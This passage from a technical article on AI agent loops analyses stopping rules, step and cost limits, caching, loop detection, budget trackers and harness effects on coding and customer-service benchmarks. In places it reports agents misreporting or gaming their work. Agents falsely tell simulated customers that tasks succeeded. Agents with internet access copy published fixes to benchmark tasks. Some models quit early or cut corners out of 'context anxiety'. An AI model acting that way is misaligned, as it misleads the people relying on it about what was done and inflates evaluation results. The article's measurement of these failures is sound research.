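while True:
    result = call_model(messages)
    if result has no tool call and no text:
        messages.append("Respond with a real output.")
    else:
        break
```

This nudge has no limit. If the model keeps returning empty output, the program keeps calling it, and the record gets longer each time. Replacing `while True` with `for attempt in range(3)` would fix the problem.

The 47 projects are only 0.7 percent of the total, but the true share could be higher. Hou and colleagues looked for missed cases only in the 264 projects where the tool had already found a candidate, and they confirmed seven more there. The filter was also inconsistent, keeping 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed failures in three runs on the same candidates. The reviewers read the code to confirm that these programs could run forever, so the study doesn't measure how often they do.

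### Which limits to set

AI SDK version 6 stops an agent after 20 steps by default. In version 5 the default was one step, so an agent could call a tool but couldn't use the result unless the developer raised the limit. The current AI SDK still limits its standard agent to 20 steps by default and logs a warning if the limit cuts off a loop that could have continued. Its `WorkflowAgent` has no default limit. Developers can also remove the standard agent's limit, but AI SDK's *isLoopFinished* suggests doing so only if they are confident that the agent will finish or care less about cost.

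Researchers often combine several limits. In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026), mini-SWE-agent could run up to 120 commands and spend up to $5, with time limits of 120 seconds per command and 2,400 seconds overall. The other harness in that study, OpenCode, has no built-in step or cost limit, so only the overall time limit applied. *CodeClash* (2025), a benchmark in which models develop competing programs, allows up to 30 steps and $1 for each round of editing.

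Each kind of limit leaves a gap:

| Limit | What can get past it |
|---|---|
| Steps | One command that never returns, or one step with hundreds of tool calls |
| Total tokens | A cheap loop with costly side effects, such as sending the same email repeatedly |
| Time | A fast loop that spends a lot before the time runs out |
| Money | A loop that uses little paid computation, or one very expensive call, if the harness adds up the cost only afterwards |

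### What fifty steps cost

Take a run that starts with 10,000 input tokens and adds 2,000 per step. By step 50, the input has grown to 108,000 tokens, but the total over all 50 calls is much larger:

50 × 10,000 + 2,000 × (50 × 49)/2 = 2.95 million tokens

Most of this total is repetition, because the harness resends the material from step 1 in each of the next 49 calls, and the material from step 49 only once. Doubling the run to 100 steps therefore raises the total to 10.9 million tokens, 3.7 times as many. Without caching, the provider has to process all of them from scratch, so processing grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

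Caching also lowers the price of the repeated tokens. A worked example by Kumar and Pandey (2026), in *TurnCost*, uses prices of $3 per million new input tokens and $0.30 per million cached ones. At those prices, and leaving out the cost of output, the run would cost:

| Steps | Input tokens | Without caching | With ideal caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 190,000 | $0.57 | $0.13 |
| 50 | 2.95 million | $8.85 | $1.18 |
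| 100 | 10.9 million | $32.70 | $3.83 |

Caching cuts the cost of the 50-step run by a factor of 7.5. The cost still grows faster than the number of steps, because the provider charges for every cached token each time the harness resends it.

Kumar and Pandey found a similar pattern in 600 published runs of coding agents, using a simulated cache. About 98.6 percent of input tokens came from the cache, and ignoring this overstated the cost by a factor of about seven. If the cache worked only half as well, that factor would be 1.45. Cost grew with the number of steps to the power 1.23, so twice as many steps cost about 2.3 times as much. The number of steps explained 84 percent of the variation in cost, compared with 4 percent for the size of tool results, partly because the total cost is a sum over steps. The dataset left out runs that had hit their iteration limit, so the most expensive runaway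 loops are missing.

A spending limit that ignores caching can stop a run far too soon. The AI SDK's documentation has a sample $0.50 limit that counts all input at $10 per million tokens, which would stop the run above after four steps. If cached tokens cost a tenth as much as new ones, the input would have cost about $0.20 by then.

Bolin explains that changing the model or the available tools partway through a Codex conversation loses the cached work. An early bug had the same effect because Codex listed some external tools in an inconsistent order. To avoid this when the user changes folder or permission settings, Codex adds a message to the end of the record instead of editing an earlier one. At step 50 of the example, a complete cache miss would raise the call's cost from about 4 cents to 32.

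Compaction shortens the record. Early versions of Codex waited for the user to type `/compact` and then replaced the conversation with a written summary. Codex now compacts the record automatically once it passes a set length. OpenAI's servers return a shorter list of items, one of which is encrypted and meant to preserve the model's understanding of the conversation.

If Codex compacted the example's record to 15,000 tokens after step 25, the 50 steps would send about 1.8 million input tokens instead of 2.95 million, not counting the compaction itself. With regular compaction, the total grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. The first call after each compaction can't reuse most of the cache, because the record is new. A runaway loop would otherwise eventually fill the context window and stop, but compaction can let it go on indefinitely, so a cap on steps or spending matters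 more.

### Detecting repeated calls

A harness can also stop a run before it reaches the cap if the agent keeps repeating actions without making progress. The simplest detector looks for the same tool call with the same arguments. It would wrongly stop the run in the date test, where the model runs the same test before and after fixing the missing import. The run would end just before the second call could show that the fix had worked.

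It is better to compare the results as well:

```
signature = (tool name, arguments, result)
if the last 3 signatures are identical:
    tell the model that it is repeating itself
if it then repeats the call again:
    stop the run
```

This version allows the second test, because the first returned an error and the second returned "1 passed". It also allows an agent to call `next_item` 500 times to work through a queue, as long as each call returns a different item.

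A loop detector raises false alarms when an agent has good reason to repeat a call. An agent checking a slow build may correctly get "still running" many times in a row, and an agent may be right to retry a call after a temporary fault. In one ImpasseBench condition, the fault cleared after two failed calls, so a detector that stopped the run at two identical failures would have ended it just before the call worked. Exempting tools that are known to involve waiting and allowing a few retries would prevent many of these false alarms.

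The same detector misses an agent that alternates between two useless calls, or that searches for "next_month", "next month" and "def next_month" in turn. A timestamp in the result also makes every call look new to the detector.

The detector can be wrong, so it makes sense to warn the model before stopping it. *TokenEconomizer* (2026) describes a controller for coding agents that first redirects a suspected failure loop and leaves uncertain cases alone. According to the paper, the controller may still mistake a difficult but productive task for a loop.

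Clearer tool results may prevent some repetition. In Kumar and Pandey's data, the harness shortened an overlong tool result 518 times. When it suggested how to narrow the request, the agent narrowed its next request 76.9 percent of the time, compared with 44.0 percent without a suggestion. No agent repeated the same command.

### Detecting a lack of progress

An agent can also get nowhere without repeating a call. Shrivastava tested a way to detect this in a loop where one model writes an answer, another criticises it and the writer revises. Software converts each draft into an *embedding*, a list of numbers *e*ₜ that represents its meaning, and then measures how much the meaning has changed:

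*d*ₜ = 1 − cos(*e*ₜ, *e*ₜ₋₁)

The loop stops when this distance is below 0.06 twice in a row, or after six rounds at most. For the question "Are both Cypress and Ajuga genera?", the distances were 0.144, 0.027 and 0.007, so the loop stopped after the fourth draft. The correct answer was "no", but the drafts grew from 16 words to 162.

Shrivastava compared several rules on 60 questions from HotpotQA. A model scored the quality of each answer from 0 to 1, and the six-round baseline averaged 0.670:

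| Stopping rule | Average rounds | Tokens against six rounds | Quality against six rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 1.0 | −86% | +0.030 |
| Fixed cap of three | 3.0 | −53% | +0.001 |
| Distance between drafts | 3.9 | −38% | −0.004 |
| Full rule | 2.4 | +129% | −0.004 |

The distance rule saved 38 percent of the tokens with no detectable loss of quality. But a fixed cap of three rounds saved more at about the same quality, and the first draft had the highest average score. The full rule, which could also stop if the critic approved or the quality score stopped rising, more than doubled token use because a model had to score every draft. Stopping only when the critic approved saved no tokens because every run went to six rounds.

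In these results, one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote, criticised and scored the answers. HotpotQA answers are short, so there was often little to revise. The scores were also too noisy to rule out a small loss of quality. The rule only measures whether the answer has changed, so a model that repeats a wrong answer will count as finished.

The rule would need changes for an agent that uses tools. In a coding run, "The test still fails" might follow two different repairs, so it would be better to track the number of failing tests or the errors they report. Even these measures could mislead, because an agent may need to read ten files before it changes anything.

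*EET* (2026) uses experience from earlier tasks to decide when to end a coding agent's run. With GPT-5-mini, it reduced mini-SWE-agent's costs by 19.4 percent, while the share of problems solved rose from 55.6 to 56.6 percent. This suggests that a good stopping rule can save money without reducing the number of problems solved. The saving was much larger with another agent, Agentless, at 55.1 percent.

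### What happens at the limit

If the harness limits the date test to three steps, it stops after the model has edited `dates.py` but before it has run the test. The edit stays in the file, whether or not it works. What the user receives depends on the harness:

- The OpenAI Agents SDK raises an error, which the application has to handle.
- The AI SDK's loop stops after a tool result, so there may be no closing message.
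- Some benchmarks submit whatever the agent has produced. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* scores the file at the required location, even if the agent never finished it.

A harness can also reserve the last model call for a report. Developers using the AI SDK can change the tool settings at each step, including to `none`, which prevents tool calls. Choosing `none` for the final step would make the model reply in text. The user then gets an explanation, but the model can't check anything else, so the prompt should ask it to say what remains unfinished and untested.

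Another option is to extend the limit once. *EET* describes a method that first caps runs at the 25th percentile of earlier runs' lengths and, if necessary, raises the cap to the median. This saves money, but some runs will end unfinished, since half of the earlier runs were longer than the median.

### Showing the agent its budget

A limit can affect an agent's choices only if the model receives information about it. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on difficult questions that it answered by searching the web. The agent made an average of 13.8 searches when allowed 30 calls for each tool, and 14.2 when allowed 100. The extra allowance made little difference because the agent usually stopped when it judged its answer good enough or was stuck.

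The researchers then added a tracker, which shows the calls used and remaining after each tool result:

| Set-up | Allowance per tool | Correct answers | Average searches | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tracker | 10 | 10.3% | 7.9 | 5.2¢ |
| No tracker | 100 | 12.6% | 14.2 | 9.9¢ |
| Tracker | 10 | 12.8% | 8.5 | 6.8¢ |

With the tracker, the agent did as well with a limit of 10 calls per tool as it did with a limit of 100 without it. When the agent had both the tracker and a limit of 100, its accuracy rose to 14.6 percent. The tracker also gives advice at the start on how to search with different amounts of budget left, so showing the remaining budget may not be the only reason for the improvement.

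Coding agents show a similar effect. The researchers who limited mini-SWE-agent to 120 commands added a counter to each tool result because, without one, agents tended to use all of them exploring and submit nothing. They don't give figures for this. CodeClash also shows agents how many steps and how much money they have used, but some models still often ran out of steps.

In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) found that telling two small Qwen3.5 models their total and remaining budget at every step wasn't enough to make them reliably complete tasks within it. With 36 steps for tasks in simulated apps, the larger model succeeded within budget 37 percent of the time and the smaller one 19 percent.

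Training with a penalty for going over budget helped. The trained agents learned to do more in each step when steps were scarce, making about 1.9 calls to the apps per step when they had ten steps and 1.5 to 1.6 when they had 32. Giving no reward to runs that went over budget produced more successes within budget, on average, than giving them a score of −1. The harsher penalty made the agents best at staying within budget, but Lamb and colleagues suggest that it also made them hesitant near the limit.

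Sharing a budget among several jobs is even harder. *R³-Bench* (2026) gives agents one visible budget for a set of easy, medium and hard problems, and reports that models struggle to divide it well.

### Stopping early as the context fills

Models can also respond to a limit they haven't reached. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025), about the company's coding agent, describes a model that consistently underestimated the space left in its context window. When it judged the window nearly full, it took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete, even with plenty of room left. Developers call this *context anxiety*.

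Cognition had to put reminders at the beginning and end of the prompt to stop the model from ending its work too early. It also turned on a context window of one million tokens but used only 200,000 of them. The model then behaved normally, which suggests that it had been responding to its estimate of the remaining space rather than to the length of the record.

*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. All 270 puzzles fit within the models' limits, including the longest, which took 4,095 moves. Models still sometimes gave up, saying that the solution would be too long. This accounted for 73.4 percent of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures, 10.7 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 5.1 percent of Gemini 2.5 Flash's.

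When models expressed this worry, they overestimated the tokens they had used by about 24 percent; otherwise, they underestimated by 19 percent. Igbinedion and colleagues argue that overestimating leads models to give up, but the researchers asked for the estimates after each attempt, so it is unclear which caused which. Fine-tuning on successful solutions without such worries cut the behavior by more than half. The puzzle involved no tools, so these rates may not apply to agent loops.

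Agents that can compact their own records may do so too soon. In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (2026), Kimi was instructed to wait until it had used 85 percent of a 128,000-token budget, and it first compacted at about 84 percent. Without the instruction, Kimi compacted at 29 percent and Claude Opus at 16 percent. Early compaction saves tokens but can lose details. Cognition found that Sonnet 4.5's own summaries sometimes left out important parts of the task, and that performance fell when the agent relied on them alone.

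Compacting the context too late also causes problems. In *CTXAgent* (2026), sessions without any context management grew to between 230,000 and 430,000 tokens. Several recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Muse Wonder, did not manage their own records successfully when allowed to. For now, it is probably safer to have the harness trigger compaction.

Showing an agent its remaining budget can help or hurt, depending on what the budget measures. The agent can plan around a count of remaining steps because that limit is real. A countdown of context tokens is misleading if the harness will compact the record and continue, because the model may wrap up its work too early.

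## Coding tasks: the same model under different loops

Coding suits agent loops because the model can use tool results to correct its mistakes in the next step. A compiler rejects code that can't run, and a test shows whether a function returns the right value. *SWE-agent* (2024), which describes an early coding harness, found that from the fifth step on, GPT-4 Turbo's successful runs consisted mostly of editing and running code. The harness also checked every edit with a linter, a program that looks for errors such as bad indentation, and discarded edits with serious errors. Without this check, the share of problems solved fell from 18 to 15 percent.

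Mistakes in code are also easy to undo, since version control keeps the old files. The score depends on the files, so the final message hardly affects it. When a SWE-agent run exhausted its $4 budget, the harness submitted whatever edits the model had made. In the date test, a model would pass a benchmark of this kind if it made a correct edit and then stopped at "I'll now run the tests", or if it finished the fix and kept rereading `dates.py` until it hit a limit. Coding scores therefore don't reflect many of the stopping errors that would bother a user.

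### Changing the harness, and changing nothing

Some published figures suggest that the harness greatly affects a model's score. In the SWE-agent paper, GPT-4 Turbo solved 11 percent of the problems with a plain shell and 18 percent with SWE-agent's own commands. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites measurements on SWE-bench Verified in which GPT-5's score varied by up to 11 percentage points between harnesses and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. It also cites swings of nearly 48 points on a smaller version of the benchmark.

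Most such comparisons run each pairing of model and harness once, but scores also change when nobody changes anything. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, used repeated runs as the yardstick. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on SWE-bench Verified, then repeated many of the runs. Four of the models attempted a large set of 447 tasks. These are the shares they solved, with a second figure where there was a second run:

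| Model | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (on 391 of the tasks) | 93.4% | 93.1% | 95.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.9%, 84.3% | 82.7%, 80.9% | 82.7%, 84.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70.1% | 79.3% | 78.2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 66.6% | 71.5%, 70.3% | 69.7% |

Averaged over these four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, with a 90 percent interval from −0.9 to 1.2. All seven models also attempted the 45 hardest tasks. On those tasks, repeating a run changed the outcome of 13 percent of tasks at the median. Changing the harness also changed the outcome of 13 percent, and changing the model changed 26 percent.

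Some pairings did show a harness effect, but its direction varied by model. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode solved 27 of the 45 hard tasks in each of two runs, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20. On the larger set, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did about equally well in both of those harnesses.

Small studies can easily miss or exaggerate such effects. Liu and Han calculate that a comparison on 45 tasks would detect a real 13-point difference only about half the time. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) tested three open harnesses on 50 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48 to 50 percent of the tasks in all three. MiniMax M2.5 solved 38 percent in Goose and 46 percent in both OpenCode and OpenHands, but the 95 percent interval for that 8-point gap runs from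 0 to 18 points.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared commercial coding agents with its own harnesses. It measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of the tasks the model completes half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. To estimate the uncertainty, it repeated the calculation on many random samples of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in a simple ReAct loop in 50.7 percent of samples, so neither harness had an edge. GPT-5 did better in Codex than in Triframe, a harness in which several model calls propose and rate each action, in 14.5 percent of samples. This favors Triframe, but the difference isn't statistically significant.

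METR's test could have missed a sizeable effect. In January 2026, METR estimated Opus 4.5's time horizon at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

Gaps elsewhere are much larger, partly because some harnesses are poorly connected to the benchmark. Liu and Han describe a study in which the same harness scored 19.1 percent with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4 percent with a full one.

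Another is the age of the models. In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) analyzed 9,374 published runs by 19 agents on SWE-bench Verified. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 19.4 points higher in OpenHands than in SWE-agent, while Claude 4 Sonnet scored only 3.8 points higher. For Claude Opus 4.5, they report a gap of 0.9 points, but this is between OpenHands and a different harness, Sonar. They conclude that harnesses matter less as models improve. In the same data, however, Claude 4 Sonnet scored 76.8 percent in another harness, EPAM-AI, about 10 points more than in SWE-agent. The gap between SWE-agent and OpenHands clearly shrank, but the evidence for a general trend is weaker.

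Changing the model made a much larger difference. With SWE-agent as the harness, scores ranged from 15.1 percent for Claude 3 Opus to 66.6 percent for Claude 4 Sonnet.

### The cost of the same result

Harnesses that solve about the same number of tasks can differ in cost. On Liu and Han's hard tasks, the most expensive harness cost 8 percent more than the cheapest with Claude Opus 5.5, but three to four times as much with GLM-5.3-Flash.

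Part of the difference is the text each harness sends with every call. Claude Code's system prompt and tool definitions take up 16,600 tokens, OpenCode's 7,000 and mini-SWE-agent's 800. Despite its short prompt, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens of the three with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, taking an average of 141 steps, compared with 104 in Claude Code.

Vats and Golev report a far larger gap, with OpenCode using about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. That figure is doubtful because Goose's reported total for Qwen works out at about 750 tokens per turn, which is too low for a loop that resends its whole record each time. Goose's count probably covers only part of what it sends, and Vats and Golev acknowledge that differences in token accounting may contribute to the gap.

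### When successful and failed runs end

The SWE-agent paper summed up its data on run length as "Agents succeed quickly and fail slowly". Successful runs with GPT-4 Turbo took a median of 12 steps, and failed ones a mean of 21. A median and a mean aren't strictly comparable, but other figures show the same pattern. The agent submitted 93 percent of its successful runs before the budget ran out, compared with 69 percent of all runs. The researchers therefore doubted that a larger budget would help much.

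*Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) also found that failed runs were longer than successful ones on SWE-bench Verified, counting each thought, action and result as a separate event. Failed runs averaged 99 events in OpenHands, compared with 54 for successful runs. The averages were 180 and 152 in SWE-agent, and 221 and 147 in Prometheus. These counts can't be used to compare the three harnesses because they didn't all run the same model. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) points out that OpenHands ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Prometheus ran DeepSeek-V3.

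Mehtiyev and Assunção's data show why having a harness cut off long runs could backfire. For each of their 19 agents, failed runs were longer than successful ones, by 14 to 112 percent. But on the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't, the successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6 for the failed ones.

Both results can hold at once. Suppose a thorough agent takes 30 steps on an easy task and 60 on a hard one, while a hasty agent takes 20 and 40. Both fail more often on hard tasks, so each agent's failures are longer on average than its successes. The thorough agent solves more tasks of both kinds, so on any one task the successful runs tend to be the longer ones. A cap of 50 steps would stop only the thorough agent, on hard tasks. Forcing the hasty agent to take more steps wouldn't necessarily make it succeed.

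The way runs fail has also changed. In the SWE-agent paper, about a third of the failed runs had used up their budget. For SWE-agent-LM-32B, a small open model described in *SWE-smith* (2025), more than half of the failed runs hit a cost or step limit, often before the model had changed any source code.

Liu and Han allowed 300 steps, but their models rarely used them all. In the first run of each pairing from their initial round, 1,133 attempts failed, and only 87 ended at a limit or in an error. In the other 92 percent, the model stopped by itself because it had either given up or wrongly judged the work finished. A higher limit would not have helped those runs, but a better check on completion might have.

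### When the tests are weak

SWE-bench scores a fix with tests that the agent can't see. During the run, the agent has only the project's existing tests and any it writes itself, and its own tests tend to reflect any mistake in its diagnosis of the problem. For example, if it treats `next_month` as failing only in January, it will write a test for January, pass it and stop.

Mehtiyev and Assunção found 12 tasks that none of the 19 agents solved, although each correct fix changed at most ten lines in one file. The best agents found the right file every time. Their fixes ran and passed the agents' own tests, but usually treated a symptom instead of the cause.

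One of these tasks concerned matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. On high-resolution screens, the library doubles a chart's resolution setting. A bug made it save the doubled value, so the setting doubled again each time someone reopened the chart, from 200 to 400 to 800. The correct fix takes three lines and restores the original value before saving. The best agent took 61 steps and edited four other files, trying to prevent the doubling on screen.

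A passing test also doesn't show where the fix came from. Agents in Liu and Han's early runs had internet access, and the DeepSeek and Qwen models looked up the published fix in 312 of 439 attempts. Of the scored attempts that used the published fix, 96 percent passed, compared with 71 percent of those that never used the network. Claude models looked up the fix in only 4 of 445 attempts. Liu and Han discarded these results and blocked internet access for the main experiment.

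Strong models may depend less on running tests than the usual argument for coding loops suggests. Liu and Han removed the shell from Claude Code, so Claude Opus 5 could edit files but not run anything. It still solved 34 of the 45 hard tasks, compared with 35 or 36 with the shell. This was a single run, so it doesn't rule out a moderate loss, but the model evidently got most of these fixes right by reading the code.

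### What the stopping rule contributes

The comparisons between whole harnesses don't isolate the stopping rule, because the tools, prompts and context handling also differ. Claude Code ends a turn at the first text-only message, while mini-SWE-agent continues until a command's output contains an end marker. Their nearly equal average scores suggest that the stopping rule matters little for short, well-specified repairs, although a better rule in one harness could be making up for worse tools.

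Other settings can differ too. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), a paper on Terminal-Bench, lists two Gemini models with default settings in Google's command-line agent and with high reasoning effort in Terminus 2. A gap between those scores might come from the reasoning setting.

Limits also affect how runs appear to fail. Vats and Golev argue that each harness fails in its own way, but they capped Goose and OpenHands at 40 turns and couldn't cap OpenCode's turns. OpenCode therefore never failed by running out of turns, and ran out of time instead.

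A small experiment by Liu and Han comes closest to a direct test. With Qwen3.8-27B, 34 OpenCode runs on the larger task set ended because a response reached its length limit, usually before the model had edited anything. All but one of these runs failed. When a response is cut off this way, Claude Code prompts the model to resume, but OpenCode doesn't.

Liu and Han modified OpenCode to send Claude Code's message whenever the last response was cut off or the agent had changed no files. They reran 41 tasks that had failed in this way, twice with the message and twice without. The average pass rate was 63.4 percent with the message and 58.5 percent without. Six tasks improved, two got worse and 33 stayed the same, so the message had no clear effect.

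The test was weak because the problem often didn't recur. All of these tasks had failed the first time, but the model now solved more than half of them with the unmodified harness. The harness sent the message in only 15 percent of the runs where it could have. The message can't help a run that doesn't need it, so a fair test would need many more runs or a task on which the model often stops early.

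Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, kept the loop fixed and varied the parts around it. In one comparison, they removed a planning tool and the instructions that went with it. This changed when the models stopped, although the stopping rule stayed the same:

| Model | Median turns, with and without planning | Solved on SWE-bench Verified, with and without planning |
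|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 40 / 5 | 25.2% / 13.6% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 74 / 108 | 65.8% / 67.8% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 53 / 68 | 68.6% / 69.0% |

The smallest model stopped before making any edit in 68.6 percent of runs without planning and 27.8 percent with it. The harness shows the model its current plan before each call, so seeing unfinished items may make it less likely to stop. For the two stronger models, planning mostly cut repeated checks after the edit, which lowered costs by about 30 percent with little change in the score. A developer who tested this prompt on only one of these models would draw the wrong conclusion about the others.

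METR saw prompts and training affect how runs end in another way. GPT-5 in Codex often ended with an offer such as "If you want, I can also commit these changes to git", although no user was there to accept. METR notes that people mostly use Codex and Claude Code interactively, which may be why neither beat METR's simpler harnesses on unattended tasks.

### Models trained for one harness

A model may work best with the tools it used in training. In its guide to GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI advises developers to start from the standard Codex prompt and copy its `apply_patch` tool exactly. The tool edits files using a patch format that OpenAI trained the model on. OpenAI calls updating the tools "a major lever" for performance and warns that unfamiliar tools take more tuning, but gives no figures. The guide's warning about preambles and early stopping also concerns the fit between model and harness.

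Fan and colleagues show that a weaker model can do much worse when it calls tools the loop doesn't provide. They removed the tools for reading, searching and editing files, leaving a shell that could do the same work. Nemotron-3 30B kept calling the missing tools. On Terminal-Bench, 66 percent of its runs ended after such a call, the average run shrank from 71 turns to 15, and its score fell from 13.5 to 3.4 percent. On SWE-bench Verified, its score fell from 25.2 to 10.2 percent.

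Whether a model does better with only the shell depends on the task as well as the model. Restricting the largest Nemotron model to the shell raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 65.8 to 69.4 percent and cut the cost by more than half. It could then combine several operations in one command. The same restriction lowered Mistral Medium 3.5's score on that benchmark from 68.6 to 45.4 percent, but raised it slightly on Terminal-Bench, where the model already used the shell for most of its work.

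Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on runs from one harness lost up to 29 points in another, while the models without that fine-tuning varied far less. In their own tests of larger commercial models, Liu and Han found no such drop. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 21 of the 45 hard tasks in DeepSeek's own harness and between 19 and 23 in the other three. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

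Liu and Han didn't test GPT-5.3-Codex, a specialised coding model, so these results don't refute OpenAI's advice. METR says its own comparison might also have come out differently with a specialised model, because it used the general GPT-5 instead of the version trained for Codex. Copying the vendor's editing tool is a sensible starting point for a specialised model. A developer can then check whether it helps by running the same tasks several times with each tool and comparing the difference between tools with the variation between identical runs.

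## Customer service, research and open-ended simulations

A coding agent can often run a test to check whether its work is finished. This is harder to check in other jobs, because a customer may have another request, a researcher can always look for one more source, and a shop that made money today has to open again tomorrow. Agents in these jobs use the same basic loop as in the date test, but their runs end for different reasons.

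### A customer who ends the conversation

In τ²-bench, the customer service benchmark in which Advani counted false successes, writing text is one of the agent's two possible actions. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, instruct the agent to send the customer a message or call a tool at each step, but never both. A second language model plays the customer from a short written scenario. In outline, the loop is:

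```
repeat:
    output = call_agent(record)
    if output is a tool call:
        run the tool and append the result
    else:
        reply = call_customer(output)
        if reply contains an end marker:
            stop
        append reply to record
```

The no-tool-call rule would not work here. One sample conversation opens with the agent writing "Hi! How can I help you today?", and the rule would end the run at that greeting. The retail agent's instructions also require it to list the details of any change to an order and get an explicit yes before making it, so the agent has to send a text-only message in the middle of the task.

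Only the customer can end the conversation, which it does by writing a stop marker once its goal is satisfied, a transfer marker if the agent has handed it to a human, or an out-of-scope marker if the scenario doesn't contain enough information to continue. The agent can start a transfer by calling a tool and announcing the handover, but the loop doesn't stop until the customer writes the marker.

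In the sample conversation, the customer's phone shows "No Service" because airplane mode is on and the SIM card is loose. The customer has tools for operating a simulated phone, and the agent has tools for the company's records. The agent looks up the account, then talks the customer through turning off airplane mode and reseating the card. Under the scenario's instructions, the customer should treat the problem as solved when the status bar shows a signal. When it does, the customer thanks the agent, the agent says goodbye, and the customer's next message contains the stop marker. This takes seven messages and one tool call from the agent, and four tool calls from the customer.

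A stray message does little harm in this loop. If the agent writes "I'll check your account now" without calling a tool, the customer can answer "OK, thanks", and the agent gets another step.

A false claim of success can do more harm, because it may persuade the customer to end the conversation. Telecom customers can check their phones, but airline and retail customers have no tools, so they know only what the agent tells them about a refund or a cancelled order. This fits Advani's results, in which false success was much rarer in telecom.

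τ²-bench also has a no-user mode for its telecom tasks. The agent receives a ticket describing the problem and what would count as solving it, along with the customer's phone tools. In the paper's example, it fixes the same phone with eight tool calls and then writes a stop marker itself. (The version that Wang and colleagues ran used a call to `done()` instead.) With nobody to talk to, text can go back to meaning "stop".

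GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, both from April 2025, succeeded less often in conversation with a user than in no-user mode, where they worked alone. The success rate fell by 18 percent for GPT-4.1 and 25 percent for o4-mini, apparently in percentage points. It was close to zero in conversations that needed more than seven actions. The two modes differ in who holds the tools, how clearly the agent receives the goal and who ends the run, so the drop reflects the whole difficulty of working through another person, not only the effect of who ends the run.

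Annotators found that the simulated customer also made errors, which were serious enough to prevent success in 13 percent of airline conversations, 12 percent of retail ones and 6 percent of telecom ones. Barres and colleagues attribute the lower telecom rate to the phone tools, which restrict what the customer can do and report. A developer who lets a model decide when the customer is satisfied should therefore check that model's judgment as well as the agent's.

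### How much evidence is enough

A research agent's final text-only message is its answer, so when it stops also determines how much evidence the answer rests on. *OpenSaC* (2026), which describes a software library for such agents, breaks the job into finding sources, reconciling them and deciding whether the evidence is sufficient. To compare labor markets across states, for example, an agent has to find figures for unemployment, employment and earnings, check how each source defines them, and match up places and months. If it overlooks a difference in definitions, it compares figures that don't measure the same thing, and no failed test reveals the mistake.

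The agent can search too little or too much, and the budget experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro shows signs of both. With the budget tracker and its advice, the agent answered more questions correctly under the same limit, so it could have found at least some of the answers it missed without them. Stopping with most of its allowance unused doesn't by itself prove that the agent stopped too soon, since more searching might have found nothing.

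The same agent can also look wasteful. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) measures the token cost per correct answer and counts a rise in that cost as over-searching, even if accuracy also rises. Using money in place of tokens, the Gemini experiment gives:

| Limit per tool, no tracker | Average searches | Correct answers | Cost per question | Cost per correct answer |
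|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 calls | 7.9 | 10.3% | 5.2¢ | 50¢ |
| 100 calls | 14.2 | 12.6% | 9.9¢ | 79¢ |

By this definition, the agent with the higher limit was over-searching. It spent 4.7 cents more per question to gain 2.3 percentage points of accuracy, or about $2.04 for each additional correct answer. That is too much to pay to settle a bet, but well worth paying to check whether two drugs interact. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* similarly argues that a chatbot can reasonably stop early, that a medical system may be right to continue, and that legal research needs such full coverage that the concept of over-searching hardly applies.

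This suggests that another search is worthwhile when Δ*v* is greater than its cost, where Δ is the increase in the chance of a correct answer and *v* is the value of a correct answer. The agent has to estimate Δ without knowing what the next search will find.

*SAAS* (2026), a paper on training search agents, uses a measure that doesn't depend on *v*. Its *redundant search ratio* is the share of searches that an agent makes after it has sufficient evidence. If an agent makes ten searches but has sufficient evidence after the fourth, the ratio is 60 percent. The paper reports substantial redundancy and concludes that models fail to judge when they have enough evidence. It separately counts searches on questions that needed none. One weakness of the ratio is that it would count a search that confirms a figure in a second source as redundant, though a careful researcher might insist on that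 search.

Training helps explain the excess searches. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 regardless of how many searches it took, a run with four searches gets the same reward as a run with ten. Because searching often helps on hard questions, training then encourages it on all questions. *SAAS* found that subtracting a fixed amount for each search is unreliable, because the point at which the model should stop searching shifts as the model changes during training. A penalty that suits the model early on may later discourage necessary searches or fail to prevent unnecessary ones.

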